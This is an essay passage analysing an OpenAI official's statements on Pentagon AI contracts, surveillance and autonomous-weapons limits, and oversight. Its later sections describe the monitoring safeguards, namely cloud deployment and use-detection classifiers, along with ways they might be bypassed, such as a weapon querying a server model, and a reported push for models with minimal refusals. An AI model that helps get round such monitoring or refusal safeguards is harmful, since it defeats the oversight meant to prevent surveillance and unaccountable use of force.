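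Others worry about attitudes at the laboratory. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, interviewed Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the laboratory's national security AI office. In a passage that van der Weij quotes, Fairchild said he had never discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues. One official's remark is weak evidence of how carefully the laboratory runs the model.

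### The Pentagon contracts

Mulligan said at the AI+ Expo that she was working on four projects, with the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the defense industry. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government. Its first project was a pilot with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million, according to its award notice. In July, the CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million.

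At Aspen she praised how these contracts work. Normally, she said, the government decides in secret what it needs and then asks industry to supply it. With AI, officials don't yet know what to ask for, so the contracts pay companies to spend time with them working out those needs together. Chhabra agreed that there was "really no other way to do it". Mulligan had told the Defense One summit that there would be no "one uniform application", Washington Technology reported, and that the right approach would depend on the use and which trade-offs the customer would accept.

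Most ambitiously, she hoped for custom models that would exist "exclusively for giving government an asymmetric advantage". So far she had seen only "pockets of excellence". The economic case is sound, because a company has little reason to build a product for a single buyer unless that buyer pays for it.

The obvious objection is that a supplier is helping to define what its customer buys. Mulligan made this harder to dismiss when she said of the government's use of AI, "We have a better insight into what it should be doing than they do." She also says the best ideas come from people in uniform. The two views are consistent only if companies know what models can do and officials know what their missions require. But in that case, companies have no special insight into what government *should* do, and an official who can't judge the technology will struggle to tell good advice from a sales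 pitch.

Competition is part of the answer, because the Pentagon gave four rivals similar contracts and can compare their advice. Its GenAI.mil platform launched with Google's model, not OpenAI's. At Aspen, Mulligan welcomed the presence of all the companies, and at Oxford she said that "no one company should dominate on this technology", according to Cherwell. Rivals can expose each other's exaggerations, but all four profit if the Pentagon concludes that it needs more frontier AI. Custom models would also weaken the competition if officials found it costly to move years of work on classified data to another company.

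The roles of buyer and seller have overlapped in other cases too. In June 2025 Weil was one of four technology executives commissioned as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, which Chhabra praised at Aspen for helping the Army work out its requirements. In *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) reported a professor's concern that Dan Driscoll's new job could raise conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced tools, training and expertise for the bodies that supervise government use of AI. Those bodies may well need the help, but they would be learning how to judge the technology from a company that sells it. Independent technical staff on the government's side would address that problem better than another partnership.

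### Who chooses a model's values

Near the end of the Aspen panel, someone asked who decides which values a model learns. Mulligan answered that "it's the AI companies themselves", without "any real regulation or oversight". She told the audience to take out their phones and read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. She said they might disagree with some of its choices and that society should debate them.

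Publishing the document makes that debate possible and gives critics a standard to hold the company to, but it doesn't give them a vote. It also can't show whether a model follows the document, which is another reason for outside testing.

Mulligan then said American companies were open about the values they instill and Chinese companies were not. That contrast is too simple, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI openly require it to uphold "core socialist values", though users can't learn from the rules how a company trained a particular model.

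Six days after the panel, Trump created an exception to her answer about regulation by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The government could now influence a model's values as a customer, without a general law on AI. Custom models for classified work would give it even more influence, and the public would find it hardest to compare those models' behavior with the Model Spec.

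## What she says about weapons, surveillance and human control

Mulligan spoke about war most directly at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025. The moderator, Kaitlan Collins, asked how AI companies' models were used on the battlefield, and what would happen if both sides had the same one. Mulligan answered, "we don't know yet". She advised against starting with battlefield use, because the models needed more testing before anyone relied on them in war fighting.

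She then said that people are scared of mass surveillance and of taking humans out of critical decisions. She said OpenAI wasn't "in the business of doing" those things "right now". She made no promise about later, saying that she didn't know what the future would hold and that the company would need to "really stress test what our policy lines are" once models were more capable. She objected to using AI in combat too early but did not rule it out in principle.

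In the same answer she praised the Pentagon's new contracts with AI companies. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on contract papers that the news site had obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI and its three rivals had agreed to build prototypes for uses that included warfighting, and to refine their models in areas that included "autonomous systems". Building a prototype is compatible with calling for more tests before anyone depends on it, but OpenAI had still agreed to work on military uses that she was telling officials to leave until later.

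Her colleague Sasha Baker sounded more ambitious in April 2026, when Nextgov quoted her as saying that AI's effects could range from easier paperwork to "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle". Baker also warned that no language model was foolproof. At Aspen, Mulligan made no similar claim about targeting.

### The war-game question

Emma Belcher asked Mulligan about recent studies in which war games that relied on AI led to nuclear use "disproportionately". Belcher suspected bias in the data and algorithms. Mulligan based her answer on the single game that OpenAI had hosted at Aspen.

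One game without nuclear use shows only that nuclear use is not inevitable, and Belcher had not claimed that it was. Even if half of all such games ended in nuclear use, a single game would end without it half the time. If one in five did, five games in a row would end without it about a third of the time.

Mulligan also didn't say who made the decisions in OpenAI's game. If people did, and used AI only for advice or background, the result is little evidence of what models would choose. A proper test would run the same crisis many times with a model making the choices, vary the scenario, and compare the results with human players' results. Mulligan could have added that even then, a simulation might not predict a real war, because a commander can reject a model's advice. Her earlier call for more testing was a better answer to Belcher than the one she gave.

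### The 2026 agreement on classified use

Seven months after Aspen, the dispute over limits on military use of AI became public. Anthropic, which already had a Pentagon contract, was negotiating to put its models on classified networks. It wanted the new contract to explicitly prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use.

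Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law left gaps. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, he said the government could legally buy commercial data about Americans and analyze it with AI. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models were too unreliable for them. The talks failed, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

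On 27 February OpenAI signed its own agreement, which Sam Altman later called "definitely rushed". The next day it published excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI also announced three red lines, which are simpler than the corresponding contract terms.

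| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording published on 28 February |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing surveillance law |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |

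The difference matters most for weapons. The red line is absolute, but the contract term applies only where another rule already requires human control. The Decoder pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a person's approval for each attack. The term alone may therefore prohibit little that Pentagon policy allows.

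OpenAI relies on technical arrangements to close that gap. The model is deployed only in the cloud, so it runs on servers that OpenAI can monitor, not on the Pentagon's own devices or weapons. OpenAI also runs classifiers that detect forbidden uses and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that these arrangements make its red lines "more enforceable" than Anthropic's, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself.

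The Decoder objected that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a server. This would be a poor design for a weapon, because an enemy could jam the connection, but it is possible. OpenAI's monitoring would then matter more than where the model runs. Monitoring is a real protection only if OpenAI can see enough of the classified work and is willing to cut off a customer at war. The company says it could end the contract over a violation, but in its July 2026 principles it accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

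The surveillance term changed within days. On 1 March, Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that the term did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The new text also rules out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from commercial sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the earlier text had named only "private information", which left out data such as location and web browsing.

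This was a substantial improvement, and it directly addressed Amodei's example. Critics then objected to the qualifying words. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, an unnamed former Pentagon official said the word "intentional" would let the department excuse almost anything as a mistake. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance".

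### How Mulligan defended the agreement

Most of the surviving record of Mulligan's public defence of the agreement is posts on X, many of them replies to worried or hostile users. These posts are less considered than a talk, but they show her under more pressure than in the UCLA interview.

She tried to reassure people that the government couldn't weaken the limits by changing the rules. In one post, Gizmodo reported, she said "applicable law" meant the law in force when the two sides signed the contract. OpenAI makes the same claim on its own page. However, the published excerpts specify a version, by date, only for the directive on autonomous weapons. "Applicable law" has no date, so the Pentagon could read it differently. When asked whether he worried about a later dispute over what was legal, Altman answered, "Yes, I am."

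She also wrote that the contract covered only defense and did not allow use by domestic law enforcement. That may be right about police agencies, but the published text allows use for domestic law enforcement, though only where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it. That act restricts military enforcement of domestic law, but it has exceptions.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, relayed another assurance from Mulligan, that the contract did not cover the intelligence community's work under Title 50. Title 50 is the part of federal law on intelligence and national security, while Title 10 covers the armed forces. Fortune (2026) reported legal scholars' objection that the two kinds of work increasingly overlap, so the Defense Intelligence Agency might analyze commercial data under Title 10. In its 2 March update, OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that none of its intelligence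 agencies would use the service without a new agreement, which seems to address that case. The affirmation is not in the new contract wording that OpenAI published, so it is unclear whether it binds the Pentagon.

Her most general argument, as The Decoder summarised it, was that people are inconsistent if they distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts but believe that Anthropic's restrictions would have held. She has a point, since no wording can restrain a government that is prepared to ignore it. But most contract disputes are about what the words mean, and an explicit ban leaves less to argue about than a reference to existing law. Anthropic wanted less room for interpretation, which didn't require it to believe that contracts enforce themselves.

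Mulligan was less willing to let people check the wording. According to The Intercept, she first promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms. On 3 March she told a user, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." OpenAI had by then published excerpts and the new surveillance wording, but excerpts can't show which exceptions appear elsewhere in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said only the contract itself could settle the matter. Her refusal also fits badly with her praise at Aspen for publishing the Model Spec so that society could debate it.

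Mulligan wrote that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place", but she did not describe the safeguards. This is consistent with her answer at Aspen, where she described what OpenAI was doing at the time and left later policy open.

She later joined a panel on developers' guardrails and government authority with Charles Cleveland of Palantir, Samuel Hammond of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, and Nathan Leamer of the consulting firm Fixed Gear Strategies. The National Security Institute's *AI on the Battlefield* page lists the panelists but doesn't attribute views to any of them, so it isn't evidence of Mulligan's position.

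### Can the Pentagon analyze commercial data?

One of her posts was wrong, or at best badly misleading. When a user asked whether the contract would allow the Pentagon to get or analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this."

The Intercept called this false. It cited a declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where Mulligan once worked, that described how the government, including the Defense Department, collected commercial data. It also cited a 2021 New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Defense Department, had bought access to Americans' location data and used it without a warrant. The department told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved this. Wyden told The Intercept that the department had bought and analyzed Americans' location and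 browsing data for years.

Tech Policy Press said the same practice was growing and that military and intelligence agencies buy the data under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work. OpenAI's contract lists that order among the rules the Pentagon must follow, so complying with the order would have offered little protection against this use.

The evidence does not prove that a court would uphold the purchases. Mulligan may have meant that they are unlawful, or that military units outside the intelligence agencies have no power to make them. Her answer is not reassuring on either reading, because under a contract for all lawful purposes the Pentagon's own lawyers make the initial decision about what is lawful, and they had already approved buying this kind of data. If she had been right, the wording added on 2 March would also have been largely unnecessary.

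The article includes no reply from Mulligan on this point. An OpenAI spokesperson sent the outlet links to Altman's earlier statements and did not answer its questions. The added wording is the best reply available, because it restricts deliberate surveillance using purchased data even if buying the data is legal.

The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. Carson co-founded a political group, partly funded by Anthropic, that campaigns for AI safety rules. The outlet disclosed both connections, adding Carson's on 12 March. They are reasons for caution about the harsher judgments of OpenAI's motives. The case against Mulligan's statement is stronger because it rests mainly on official documents and earlier reporting.

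### What the contract papers added

In September 2026, papers from the lawsuit showed a little more of what OpenAI had signed. The Intercept reported that the 27 February version allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help personnel install and use the system. OpenAI had already said its engineers would help the government, with safety researchers "in the loop". The government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section, so the public can't see what power those researchers have.

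The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described contract text that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, so a model that almost never refused would weaken the technical protection OpenAI relies on.

OpenAI said that the text was an early Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon later said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text. The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model,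 but they don't show that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

### OpenAI's later limits and oversight

OpenAI has since done some of the policy review that Mulligan foresaw at Aspen. In July 2026 the company published general principles for national security work, saying its approach had changed because AI's abilities, safeguards and global threats had changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the principles also apply to the existing Pentagon work and are consistent with the February restrictions.

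The principles are looser on weapons than the February red line. They oppose systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but they don't require "a human decision on every discrete system action". People could instead approve the type of target, the area and the duration in advance. OpenAI says uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" and need closer scrutiny. The Pentagon contract still has its own restrictions, but another customer might get more freedom.

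Other parts are stricter or more precise. Human judgment must be "meaningful in practice", so it is not enough for a person to approve whatever the system recommends. The company also rules out using AI within a country to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to fabricate evidence. It supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would reduce the reliance on private contracts that critics objected to in March.

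In August, OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits over the next year to the public bodies that oversee government use of AI. It also plans to test tools that let their reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a decision made with AI, while those bodies keep control of the evidence and findings. With such records, officials outside the Pentagon could check how it had used the system, which they could not do from Mulligan's posts. The public would still have to rely on what those officials chose to disclose.
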